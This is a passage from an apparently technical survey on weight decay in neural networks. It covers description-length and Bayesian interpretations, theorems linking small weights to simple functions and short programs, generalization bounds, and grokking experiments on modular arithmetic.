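Information theory gives the same objective a second interpretation. If a sender and a receiver agree on a probability for every possible message, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, so a message with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle holds that the best model of some data minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors.

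Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), explain how this applies to a neural network. The sender and the receiver both have the inputs, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender trains a network and transmits its weights, followed by its error on each example. The receiver runs the network and adds the errors to recover the correct outputs exactly. Fitting noise shortens the description of the errors but lengthens the description of the weights.

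An arbitrary real number would take infinitely many bits, so the sender rounds each weight to a grid with step t. Under a Gaussian prior, a grid value w has a probability of about t times the density at w. Its cost in bits is therefore

log₂(1/t) + log₂(τ√(2π)) + w²/(2τ² ln 2).

Only the last term depends on w, and it is proportional to w². The code length for the errors is likewise a constant plus a term proportional to the sum of their squares. Minimizing the total message length is therefore again equivalent to minimizing the ridge objective, with λ = σ²/τ².

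With τ² = 10 and t = 0.01, encoding a weight of 0 takes 9.6 bits and encoding a weight of 8 takes 14.2. Transmitting the weights (8, −6) takes 7.0 more bits than transmitting (1.6, 0.3), but transmitting the errors then takes 0.6 fewer. The net difference of 6.4 bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor of 86 from the Bayesian calculation.

The derivation assumes that every weight needs the same precision and that the grid is much finer than τ. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits". In the example, rounding to the nearest whole number along the direction where both weights rise together adds about 0.17 to the squared error, but rounding along the direction where one rises and the other falls adds less than 0.001. Using whole numbers instead of hundredths in the second direction would save 6.6 bits, about as much as the entire difference between the two messages.

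Under this code, even a zero weight takes 9.6 bits, the fixed part of every weight's code length. These fixed bits add up to the same total as long as the number of weights stays the same, so they don't affect training. They would matter when comparing a large network with a small one.

### Weight decay reaches neural networks

Geoffrey Hinton reported in 1987 that weight decay improved a neural network's generalization. Other researchers tried to reduce the number of weights. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, took their inspiration from minimum description length and proposed a penalty that comes closer to counting. The usual formula for weight elimination is

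λw²/(w₀² + w²)

for each weight, with w₀ a chosen scale. At w₀ = 1, a weight of 0.1 costs 0.01λ, a weight of 3 costs 0.9λ and a weight of 10 costs 0.99λ. Small weights shrink much as they do under an L2 penalty, while large ones incur an almost flat charge, as in subset selection. Weigend and colleagues interpreted the penalty as an assumption about the prior distribution of the weights, and used it to forecast sunspots and exchange rates. (If the weights can be arbitrarily large, no proper prior matches the formula exactly, because the implied density levels off instead of falling to zero.)

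Krogh and Hertz wanted to explain why plain weight decay worked. When a linear network has fewer examples than weights, changing the weights in some directions doesn't affect the training outputs. Without decay, gradient descent leaves the weights at their random starting values along those directions, and these values affect the answers on new inputs. Even a tiny amount of weight decay gradually removes these random values and leads to the smallest weights that fit the examples. Krogh and Hertz showed that this solution is the best on average.

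Krogh and Hertz could prove less for non-linear networks, where the weight settings that fit the examples perfectly form a curved valley. A small decay selects the point in this valley with the smallest weights. They acknowledged that this need not be the best strategy, but called it sensible "from a philosophical point of view", because the solution has the smallest complexity "in a loose sense" and is "the one that Ockham would probably have chosen". This refers to Occam's razor, the principle that explanations should not be more complex than necessary. They showed mathematically that decay favors small weights, but linked small weights to simplicity only by analogy.

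They tested the method on NetTalk, the task of learning to pronounce English words. Their network had about 8,400 weights and trained on 400 to 5,000 words. On 1,000 other words, weight decay clearly reduced the squared error but had a smaller effect on the share of wrong sounds. The test words came from the same collection as the training words, so the result is evidence about ordinary generalization.

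By 1999 the interpretation was textbook material. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) presents small weights as a way to build in a bias for "simple or smooth functions". Its argument is about smoothness rather than description length. Large weights tend to cause sharp transitions inside a network, so that small changes in the input produce large changes in the output.

### MacKay's evidence framework

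The formula λ = σ²/τ² requires a value for τ², which the analyst usually does not know. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, inferred such constants from the data with a framework he credited to Stephen Gull and John Skilling. It treats λ as another unknown and ranks its values by the evidence, which is the probability of the data after averaging over all the weights that the prior allows:

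evidence(λ) = ∫ P(data | w) P(w | λ) dw.

Suppose a model has one weight, its prior is uniform over a range of width 20, and the data narrow the weight to a range of width 0.2. The evidence is roughly the likelihood at the best fit multiplied by 0.2/20, or 0.01. MacKay calls this multiplier the Occam factor. A prior of width 2 that also contains the best fit has an Occam factor of 0.1, so its evidence is ten times as high. A much narrower prior would exclude the best fit and lose more in likelihood than it gained from a larger Occam factor.

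Neither of these uniform priors favors small weights over large ones within its range. The Occam factor still penalizes a model that could have produced many other data sets, or that needs fine tuning to produce this one. MacKay's framework therefore favors simpler models in a way that is separate from a Gaussian prior's preference for small weights.

For a Gaussian prior, the evidence is highest where

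τ² = (w₁² + w₂² + …)/γ and σ² = squared error/(n − γ).

Here γ is the number of weights that the data determine, which is the same as the effective degrees of freedom in ridge regression. A program can alternate between fitting the weights and updating these two variances, so it needs no separate data to choose λ.

In the noisy two-predictor sample, with the noise variance known to be 1, the evidence is highest at τ² ≈ 1.5. That gives λ ≈ 0.67 and weights of about (0.85, 0.65). Least squares gave (8, −6), and the true weights are (1, 1). Under this prior, the large gap between 8 and −6 is probably noise. Two weights are very few for estimating a variance, though, and other samples would give quite different values of τ².

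In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay trained a hundred networks of varying complexity on the same interpolation problem. The networks that fitted their training data best did not have the lowest test error. The evidence tracked test error closely, but much less closely when he forced all the weights to decay at the same rate. Input and output weights can have quite different scales, so one τ² for all of them is a poor prior, though the most common form of weight decay uses a single rate.

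MacKay also noted that nobody had yet established a theoretical connection between the evidence and generalization. The evidence measures how probable the observed data are under a model, and does not directly measure how well that model will predict new data.

### Paying for the information in noisy weights

Hinton and van Camp wanted a message length that did not pay for useless precision. They replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution that has its own mean m and standard deviation s, and trained both numbers. If the prior has mean zero and standard deviation τ, describing the weight costs

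[ln(τ/s) + (s² + m² − τ²)/2τ²]/ln 2 bits.

At τ = 1, a weight with mean 1 takes 6.6 bits to encode if s is 0.01 and 1.2 bits if s is 0.5. Noisier weights take fewer bits but increase the network's expected error, so training has to balance the two when setting each weight's precision. If s and τ are the same fixed values for every weight, only the m² term varies, and the method reduces to ordinary weight decay. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) relies on this equivalence when it uses a weight penalty as a measure of complexity.

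A noisy weight adds little to the code length, even though the sender must transmit a precise value for it, because the accounting uses an argument known as "bits back". The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a value from the weight's distribution, and transmits that value, counting its full length in bits. Once the receiver has reconstructed the correct outputs, he can rerun the same training to recover the distribution. From the distribution and the transmitted value, he can work out which random bits the sender used. The receiver has then received those bits too, so the sender subtracts them from the length of the message. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with introducing the idea in 1990. They add that the resulting code length also gives a lower bound on MacKay's evidence, which connects the two approaches.

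Hinton and van Camp tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each. The network had 521 weights and only 105 training examples. On 420 test examples, they divided its squared error by the error of always guessing the average:

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, weight decay | 0.317 |
| Network, noisy weights | 0.286 |
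| Ridge regression, λ chosen on the test data | 0.291 |

Noisy weights did slightly better than ordinary weight decay on this one task. Ridge regression had an unfair advantage because of how it was tuned, as Hinton and van Camp pointed out for a network tuned in the same way. Its result still suggests that a linear rule was nearly sufficient. Weight decay may have helped the network mainly by keeping its hidden units in the range where they act almost linearly.

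Hinton and van Camp's prior for the weights was a mixture of five Gaussians that adapted during training, and they did not count the length of its description. The shortest total message came from a useless network, in which all the weights except one were equal and negative and the relative error was about 1. To avoid this solution, they phased in the description length of the weights gradually, starting at 5 per cent of its full value. They called the result "a serious embarrassment" for either the minimum description length principle or their method of describing weights. Their objective thus ranked the useless network above their good one, so optimizing it better would have made the predictions worse.

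*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) extended this kind of training to most types of network. Earlier versions had worked for only a few simple designs.

### Weights, functions and single best estimates

A prior over weights assigns probabilities to functions only indirectly. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by u and then by v. It computes the same function for (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but the squared weights sum to 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. Write a for the product uv. The smallest sum of squares that produces a given a is 2|a|, so minimizing

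½(z − uv)² + ½λ(u² + v²)

amounts to minimizing ½(z − a)² + λ|a|, which is the lasso. An L2 penalty directly on a would instead give ridge. The two models can compute exactly the same functions and both have Gaussian priors on their weights, yet they prefer different functions.

The MAP estimate also depends on how the analyst expresses the weights. Suppose the posterior for a positive weight is a bell curve with its peak at 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, cut off at zero. If the analyst works with the logarithm of the weight instead, the peak moves to a weight of 1.21. The probability that the weight lies in any given range stays the same, but the height of the density changes because equal steps in the logarithm cover a narrower range of weights when the weights are small. In the coding interpretation, the analyst has replaced an evenly spaced grid of weights with one that is finer near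 zero.

A single estimate can also misrepresent a Gaussian prior. With 200 weights and τ = 0.1, the density is highest where all the weights are zero, but in a random draw the squared weights sum to about 2, and the sum falls below 1.6 only about once in fifty draws. The prior amounts to a belief that the weights have a typical size of 0.1. Estimates are smaller because they move toward zero wherever the data leave the weights uncertain. In the Dive into Deep Learning experiment, the penalized weights had a length of about 1.2, compared with 1.4 for the true weights.

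*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* proves a close relationship between the smallest sufficient weights and the shortest program for one class of networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can grow without limit. It finds that this relationship does not readily extend to priors. When all the weights are drawn independently from one distribution, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare if the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit. If that number stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. The paper calls these negative results partial and cites positive findings by other researchers for networks without loops. It also notes that the decoupled weight decay common in large models breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation.

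### What a richer prior can fix

Bayesians can answer several of these objections by averaging the predictions of many weight settings, in proportion to their posterior probability, instead of reporting a single best setting. That average does not depend on how they express the weights, as long as they convert the prior correctly. Hinton and van Camp considered the full calculation correct but intractable for neural networks. It has to be approximated with random sampling or a simplified posterior.

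A hierarchical prior gives the unknown τ² its own distribution, or uses a separate τ² for each group of weights. A model with such a prior can learn that one layer needs larger weights than another, or that most weights cluster near 0 and a few near 1. Hinton and van Camp conceded that a prior adapted to the data is "a funny kind of prior", but suggested that a distribution over possible priors could make sense of it.

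Learning τ² from the training data does not identify a proxy, such as the second predictor in the earlier example with true weights of (2, 0). Someone who already suspected that predictor of being a proxy could keep τ² = 10 for the first weight and set τ² = 0.01 for the second. The average estimate would then be about (1.82, 0.002), compared with (1.04, 0.86) under ordinary ridge. If the suspicion were wrong and the true weights were (0, 2), the same prior would still put nearly all the weight on the first predictor.

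## Theorems on which functions small weights can compute

A penalty acts on a network's weights, but we care about the function they compute. The norm of the weights is their overall size, measured here by the sum of their squares or of their absolute values. Weights with very different norms can compute the same function, as the product uv in the previous section showed. Theorists have still worked out which functions small weights can compute for several types of network.

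### Rescaling and the representation cost

The standard building block of these networks is the ReLU neuron. With one input x, it contributes

w × max(0, ax + b)

to the output, which is zero until ax + b becomes positive and then follows a straight line. Multiplying a and b by a positive number c and dividing w by c leaves this contribution unchanged for every x. With a = 8 and w = 2, half the sum of the squared weights is ½(64 + 4) = 34. With a = 4, w = 4 and b halved, the neuron computes the same thing and the figure is 16. With a = 800 and w = 0.02, it is 320,000.

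The norm of a given network is therefore a poor guide to its function. A more meaningful quantity is the representation cost, the smallest norm with which a given type of network can compute the function. For one neuron it follows from the identity

½(a² + w²) = |a||w| + ½(|a| − |w|)².

Rescaling changes only the last term, which is zero when |a| = |w|, so the smallest penalty is |a||w|. This doesn't include the constant b, because the theorems below use a penalty that excludes such constants.

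An L2 penalty balances the neurons without further help. If |a| and |w| differed, a slight rescaling would lower the penalty and leave the training loss alone, so no unbalanced network can minimize the penalized objective. For a whole hidden layer, minimizing the L2 penalty then amounts to minimizing

|a₁||w₁| + |a₂||w₂| + …,

which is an L1 penalty on the strengths of the neurons. This is how the product uv turned ridge into the lasso. When neurons have several inputs, |a| becomes the length of the list of input weights, so the penalty tends to switch off whole neurons and not single connections. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, point out that with N training examples, some optimal network needs at most N + 1 neurons, however many are available.

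### The cost of a bend

Savarese and colleagues worked out the representation cost exactly for functions of one input and networks with a single hidden layer of unlimited width. Each neuron adds one bend to the function, at the point where its contribution leaves zero, and the slope changes there by |a||w|. That is also what the neuron costs. The cheapest network for a function f therefore costs at least the total change in slope, which is

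∫ |f″(x)| dx.

A network needs neurons even to compute a straight line, which has no bends. It can compute sx with one neuron for positive x and another for negative x, each adding |s| to the weight penalty. The exact theorem accounts for such cases by taking the larger of two numbers: the integral, and the absolute value of f′(−∞) + f′(+∞), the sum of the slopes at the two far ends. For the line sx, the second number is 2|s|, which equals the total penalty for the two neurons.

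The function |x| has one bend, where the slope goes from −1 to 1, so its norm is 2. A zigzag with the same slopes and k bends has a norm of 2k. The height of the teeth does not matter. A zigzag with 1,000 bends and teeth 0.001 high has a norm of 2,000, although it stays within 0.001 of a flat line, whose norm is 0. The number of bends does not matter by itself either, since a slope that rises from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the norm whether it does so in one corner or in a hundred small steps. For this type of network, a small norm therefore implies a limited kind of smoothness. This is different from having a short program. The function sin(100x), one of the rapidly oscillating functions from the opening section, has a short program but a norm of about 6,400 between x = 0 and x = 1.

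Savarese and colleagues also asked which function a network learns if it fits its training points exactly with the smallest norm. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines always achieves the smallest norm, but usually other functions do too. They trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons on the same ten points with a very weak penalty. Both networks reached the minimum, 4.35, but learned visibly different functions.

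The ambiguity is greatest outside the range of the data. Take the five points from the opening section, (1, 1) to (5, 5). The line y = x has a penalty of 2. A function that is flat up to x = 1 and then follows the line needs only one neuron and has a penalty of 1, the lowest possible for an exact fit. A function that follows the line up to x = 5 and then stays at 5 also has a penalty of 1, as do various compromises between the two. At x = 10, these functions can give any value from 5 to 10, and the penalty is the same for all of them.

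*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the analysis to functions of several inputs.

### How depth changes the cost

Representation cost belongs to a function and a type of network together, and depth can change it drastically. Consider a block of two neurons that computes

2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The block's weight penalty is 2 + 4 = 6. Feeding the output into a second copy of the block gives two peaks, a third copy gives four, and ten copies give a zigzag with 1,023 bends and slopes of 1,024 and −1,024. The penalty for this zigzag would be 1,023 × 2,048, or about 2.1 million, in a network with a single hidden layer, but it is 60 for the stack of ten blocks. If a network could run its output through the same block ten times, the penalty would be only 6, because the network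 would store the weights once. The zigzag's complexity, as measured by the penalty, therefore depends heavily on the network's architecture.

Depth also changes which functions an L2 penalty favors. If L weights in a chain multiply to a product a, the smallest sum of squares that achieves it is L|a|^(2/L). Making the product 16 times as large multiplies that sum by 256 when L = 1, by 16 when L = 2, by 4 when L = 4 and by 2 when L = 8. The penalty on a is the ridge penalty when L = 1 and the lasso penalty when L = 2. As L increases further, it approaches a fixed amount for each non-zero product, whatever its size, as in subset selection. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) describes the corresponding result for deep fully connected networks. To a first approximation, their representation cost reflects a form of rank, roughly the number of separate quantities that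 must pass through the narrowest point of the computation.

### Small circuits

A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can also compute a function, and the number of gates is another measure of the function's complexity. No known method for finding the smallest circuit that fits given data does much better than trying every possibility. Jacot suggests that neural networks may be able to solve an approximate version of this problem.

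The theorem concerns residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its own input. Jacot does not use the sum of squares, which behaves badly in deep networks. The simplest form of the measure is instead

R = Σ |wᵢ| × (how strongly the output responds to wᵢ).

This is an L1 penalty in which a weight counts for more if it has more influence. Rescaling a neuron leaves R unchanged, because a weight that becomes c times as large has 1/c times as much influence per unit.

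A small R means that most of the network is dispensable. Suppose we delete connections at random, sparing the influential ones more often, and enlarge the survivors so that the output stays right on average. Jacot's estimate is that about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the typical error below ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whether the network started with a million or a billion. A pruned network is easy to turn into a small circuit. In the opposite direction, Jacot shows how to build a residual network with a limited R from a sequence of small circuits. (The estimate for pruning is only a heuristic. The proof needs a more complicated version of R.)

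The bounds in the two directions do not match. Minimizing R guarantees a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size, ignoring smaller factors, so if 1,000 gates are enough, the resulting circuit could have up to about a million. This guarantee holds only for functions hard enough to approximate that halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Jacot infers from published measurements that language modelling meets this condition by a wide margin.

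R also depends partly on smoothness. A circuit needs very few gates to output "yes" above a threshold and "no" below it, but no network with a finite R computes that jump exactly. Jacot has not shown that training minimizes R, and ordinary weight decay does not penalize R directly. The theorem therefore makes a link between small weights and small circuits plausible, but does not establish one for ordinary weight decay.

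### Short logical formulas

Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, get an exact correspondence by making the network much simpler. Its inputs are all 0 or 1, and so is its output. Any such function has a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is a list of clauses joined by "or", where each clause joins some inputs or their negations by "and". "Exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1", for example, becomes

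(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁).

This formula has length 4, since it mentions an input four times.

In the network, every weight from an input to a hidden neuron is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden neuron represents one clause of a DNF formula. For example, a neuron with weights 1 and −1 computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and 0 otherwise. Each non-zero weight corresponds to one mention of an input in the formula, so the smallest norm in this layer is exactly the length of the shortest DNF formula. L1 and L2 agree because 1 and −1 both have absolute value 1 and square 1.

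Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), tested what a penalty adds. The networks had seven binary inputs, giving 128 possible cases, and were trained on 16 to 96 of them. Many of the target functions were parities, which are 1 when an odd number of chosen inputs are 1. The shortest formula for a parity of k inputs has length k × 2^(k−1), or 32 for four inputs and 448 for seven. Because the weights could not change gradually, Mingard replaced gradient descent with a procedure that proposes random changes and accepts or rejects them.

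A penalty improved the networks' performance on the remaining cases for parities of up to four inputs. For four inputs, the trained network contained the shortest formula, which has eight clauses of four inputs each. The penalty was not enough for larger parities, and on the parity of all seven inputs, the networks got worse with more training data.

Counting formula lengths shows why. Suppose that 127 of the 128 cases are in the training set. If the true answer in the missing case is 1, a formula that gives 0 there can drop a whole clause, which shortens it from 448 to 441. If the true answer is 0, a formula that gives 1 there can remove one input from each of seven neighbouring clauses, which also shortens it to 441. Either way, the shortest formula that fits the training data is wrong about the missing case, so a perfect minimizer of the penalty would be too.

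Even without a penalty, these networks tend to compute functions with short formulas. Mingard drew 100 million random weight settings for a network with four inputs, and functions with short formulas generally came up far more often than those with long ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, studies the same tendency in more conventional networks. According to the thesis, drawing the initial weights from a wider range can weaken this tendency, and the networks then generalize poorly. A weight penalty therefore strengthens a bias that the network's design already creates, and experiments have to separate the two effects.

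### Short programs

Parity also shows that a function can have a short program without having a short DNF formula. A program can compute the parity of any number of inputs by going through them one at a time and tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd. This requires a loop, which DNF formulas and ordinary feed-forward networks don't have.

In the 2026 preprint *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat analyses a network with a loop. Transformers are the networks behind today's language models, and a looped transformer applies the same layers again and again. In Musat's version, the network gains one more slot of working memory at each step, so it can run any program. Its weights have fixed precision, which means that each is a whole multiple of some step δ, up to a fixed maximum. The theorem is

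(smallest possible sum of |w|^p) / δ^p ∼ K / log₂ K,

where p is 1 for an L1 penalty and 2 for an L2 penalty. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function, the length in bits of its shortest program. The sign ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows.

The value of p makes no difference because every non-zero weight has size at least δ. A weight of size δ adds δ to the L1 sum and δ² to the L2 sum, so after division by δ^p it contributes 1 in both cases. Larger weights contribute more. The left side is therefore at least the number of non-zero weights, and it is close to that number if nearly all of them have size δ. With unlimited precision, non-zero weights could be arbitrarily small, so the norm would not limit their number and this argument would fail.

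To show that the norm cannot be much smaller than K/log₂ K, Musat turns the network into a program. Neurons with no incoming connections do nothing, so the program can omit them. If N non-zero weights remain, they connect at most about N neurons. The program lists the weights, with about log₂ N bits for each location and a few more for each value. It also includes a fixed routine that runs the network. Its length is N log₂ N bits plus a smaller term proportional to N. This program cannot be shorter than K bits, the length of the shortest program for the function, so N cannot be much below K/log₂ K.

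Musat shows that a norm of about K/log₂ K is enough by storing the shortest program in a network's pattern of zero and non-zero weights. Choosing which 1,000 weights are non-zero in a 1,000 by 1,000 table can record about 11,400 bits, or more than 11 bits per non-zero weight. The number of bits per non-zero weight grows roughly like log₂ K as the table gets larger. A small circuit steps through the table and copies the program into working memory, and a fixed set of other weights then executes it. Both become negligible next to the table as the program gets longer.

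The formula gives about 52,000 minimal weights for a program of about a million bits (2²⁰), but this is not a reliable count because the formula describes the limit of very long programs. The table in the proof would have more than 386,000 non-zero weights at that size, over seven times as many. It would still have twice as many as the formula gives at a trillion bits, and about a third more at 2¹⁰⁰ bits, which is far longer than any real program. Better constructions may exist, but Musat's proof does not include one.

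The theorem also cannot settle close comparisons, because it concerns a ratio. Suppose one program is a million bits long and another is the same program with a 200-bit exception for some rare situation. Their lengths differ by only 0.02%, and the theorem does not determine which of the two functions has the smaller norm. This is a serious gap for a designer who worries about rare exceptions to good behaviour.

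Musat also considers adding the norm as a penalty to a training loss. If the loss is the number of bits needed to describe the data given the model, the ideal penalty would be K itself. The norm is smaller than K by a factor of log₂ K, so the strength λ has to make up the difference. When the shortest total description is a million bits long, λ should add about 20 bits for each minimal weight. Nobody knows this length in advance, but λ depends only on its logarithm, so overestimating the length by a factor of two raises the penalty per weight only from 20 bits to 21. With this λ, the model with the lowest penalized loss describes the data almost as briefly as the best possible model. Again, the guarantee is about the ratio of total lengths, and the two models may compute different functions.

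The result applies to the global optimum over networks of every size, and Musat does not analyse whether training gets close to it. A network that stores a program as a pattern of zeros and then interprets it seems hard for gradient descent to find. The theorem also requires a loop, which most current networks do not have in this form (though a language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back has something similar). Musat could not extend the match from the smallest norm to whole priors, as the previous section described. A further obstacle is that a prior that falls exponentially with the norm has an infinite total, because the number of functions grows faster with K than the prior shrinks. Musat reports using language models extensively to construct the proofs, while checking each step.

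Musat hopes the theorem will help explain grokking, in which a network begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples. So far, the theorem establishes that a small norm can in principle mean a short program, for networks that can run programs.

### Bounds on the error

The theorems above connect small weights with simple functions. A separate line of work connects small weights directly with low error on new examples. Peter Bartlett argued in 1996 that the size of a network's weights can matter more for generalization than their number. A well-known later result is the bound in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). In the form given by *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), and without its logarithmic factors, it is roughly

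test error ≤ training error + B × (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_D) × T / (γ√m).

In this formula, m is the number of training examples, B limits the size of the inputs, and s₁ to s_D are the largest factors by which the D layers can stretch their inputs. T is another factor that depends on the weights. The margin of an answer is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The training error also counts correct answers with a margin below γ as errors.

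The bound has to include both the stretching factors and the margin, because multiplying the last layer by 10 makes every margin ten times as large without changing any answers. A bound that divided by the margin alone would improve tenfold. Here the product of the stretching factors also grows tenfold, which cancels the improvement.

The product is also the bound's main weakness. If each of ten layers can double its input, the product is 1,024. Even if B, T and γ all equal 1, the last term then drops below 1 only with more than a million examples. With fewer, the bound is at least 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing about the error rate. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, judged almost all existing bounds to be vacuous in this sense for the deep learning tasks of the time.

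Musat derives a different bound by counting bits. If a looped transformer fits all n training examples, then with high probability its error rate on new ones is below about (N log₂ N)/n plus smaller terms, where N is again the norm in minimal units. For N = 65,536, the numerator is about a million, so a hundred million examples would reduce the main term to about 1 per cent. The formula does not include the network's total number of weights. Like the margin bound, this one assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, so neither bound covers distribution shift.

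### Do norms predict generalization?

A bound can be far too loose and still rank networks correctly. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers on two data sets, varying seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, optimizer and strength of weight decay. They stopped each run at the same training loss, then computed 40 complexity measures for each network. A good measure should be higher for networks with a larger gap between test and training error.

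In their data, a measure that tracked only the depth of the network would have had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap. To guard against such coincidental correlations, they also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings, which reduced the depth measure's score to 0.11.

Many measures based on norms were poor predictors of the generalization gap. Some correlated negatively with it, so networks with larger norms tended to generalize better, particularly when the training procedure added randomness. The product of stretching factors, the core of the 2017 bound, had a very strong negative correlation. Measures of how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly were the best predictors overall.

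*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) examines how stable such measures are, focusing on the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path from input to output and combines the results over all paths. Rescaling a neuron does not change the path norm, so it is a natural candidate for avoiding the rescaling problem. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, the version with absolute values is the sum of |a||w| from the start of this section.

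They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing. Under gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimizer at the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and showed no steady trend. With Adam's learning rate reduced to a tenth, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell about ten-thousandfold with more data. The test error was nearly the same in all three set-ups.

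The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training example. It slowly declined under gradient descent with momentum, but under Adam at the same learning rate it kept rising, for a total increase of about a hundredfold over all of training. Normalization, which is common in modern networks, further weakens the link between the size of the weights and the function they compute. A normalized layer rescales its signals to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before it by a constant does not change the output. Zhang and Louis prove that two training runs with different schedules can compute the same function at every step while the weights of one grow far larger than those of the other.

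These tests count against using a trained network's norm to predict how well it will generalize. They count less against the theorems, which concern the smallest norm a network needs to represent a function, a quantity nobody can calculate for a large network. They also don't show that adding a penalty is useless. Jiang and colleagues considered testing each measure by penalizing it, but rejected the idea because training already favors some solutions without an explicit penalty. A penalty might appear to do nothing because it duplicated one of these existing biases.

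Zhang and Louis had more success with a measure that ignores the trained weights. It is the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. This probability is high if the data agree with a function that many settings of the weights compute. Unlike the path norm, the measure correctly ranked three image data sets by difficulty and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. Because it does not depend on how the network was trained, it cannot reflect the effect of the optimizer or a weight penalty.

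## Small experiments in which the right answer is known

Theorems can establish how small the weights for a given function can be, but it takes experiments to find out whether training with a penalty produces the intended function. This is easiest to check on toy tasks, where the researchers wrote the rule themselves. Most of this work uses modular arithmetic tables or small artificial languages.

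### Memorizing first and generalizing later

Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock. With the numbers 0 to 96, 0 comes after 96, so 90 + 10 gives 3. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on part of a modular arithmetic table and tested it on the missing entries. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the model could learn that 4 comes after 3 only from the examples.

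In Power and colleagues' best-known run, the network learned division from half of the table. It got nearly all of those entries right within a thousand steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right. They called this late generalization grokking. The loss on the other half rose until about step 100,000, so anyone who had stopped training when it began to rise would have kept a network that had only memorized the entries it was trained on.

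That run had no weight decay, because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalization can begin. They compared training methods on another table, which combines the 120 ways of reordering five objects. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as many examples as with most other methods. Decay toward the random starting weights, instead of toward zero, was almost as effective. They inferred that weight decay helps partly, but not only, because small weights suit the task.

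The network failed to generalize on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y, it did not generalize within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. A network may therefore fail to find a rule that has a short formula.

### A circuit that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does modular addition once it has generalized. With 113 numbers, it places each number a on a circle, at an angle of θa, where θ is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network can do with products of sines and cosines:

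cos(θ(a + b)) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb.

The network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(θ(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for any other. With a single k, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 for one k usually scores much lower for another. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the circuit and observing the effect.

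They divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The rotation circuit grows gradually while test performance is still poor, and the network later removes the components that memorized the examples. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the jump in test performance comes during cleanup, when the general circuit becomes strong enough to compete with the noise from the memorized answers.

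Other circuits can also give perfect answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same addition table. Circuits for multiplication looked especially disorderly because they seemed to use every possible value of k. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent disorder to the way the numbers were written. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so 6 × 4 is 3⁷, which equals 3. When each number is written as a power in this way, multiplication becomes addition of exponents, and the circuit uses a few rotations.

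### Why decay would favor the general circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking by comparing how large the weights in the two kinds of circuit need to be. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, that is, by giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores need larger weights, but weight decay shrinks the weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights.

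Suppose the score of the right answer on each training example is g + m, where g comes from a general circuit and m from a memorizing one. In a two-layer circuit, doubling all the weights quadruples both the output and the sum of squared weights, so the penalty is proportional to the output. Suppose the penalty is g for the general circuit and 4m for the memorizing one. For a total score of 10, the penalty is then 40 if the score comes from the memorizing circuit and 10 if it comes from the general one. The training loss is the same in both cases, so weight decay gradually moves the network from the memorizing circuit to the general one.

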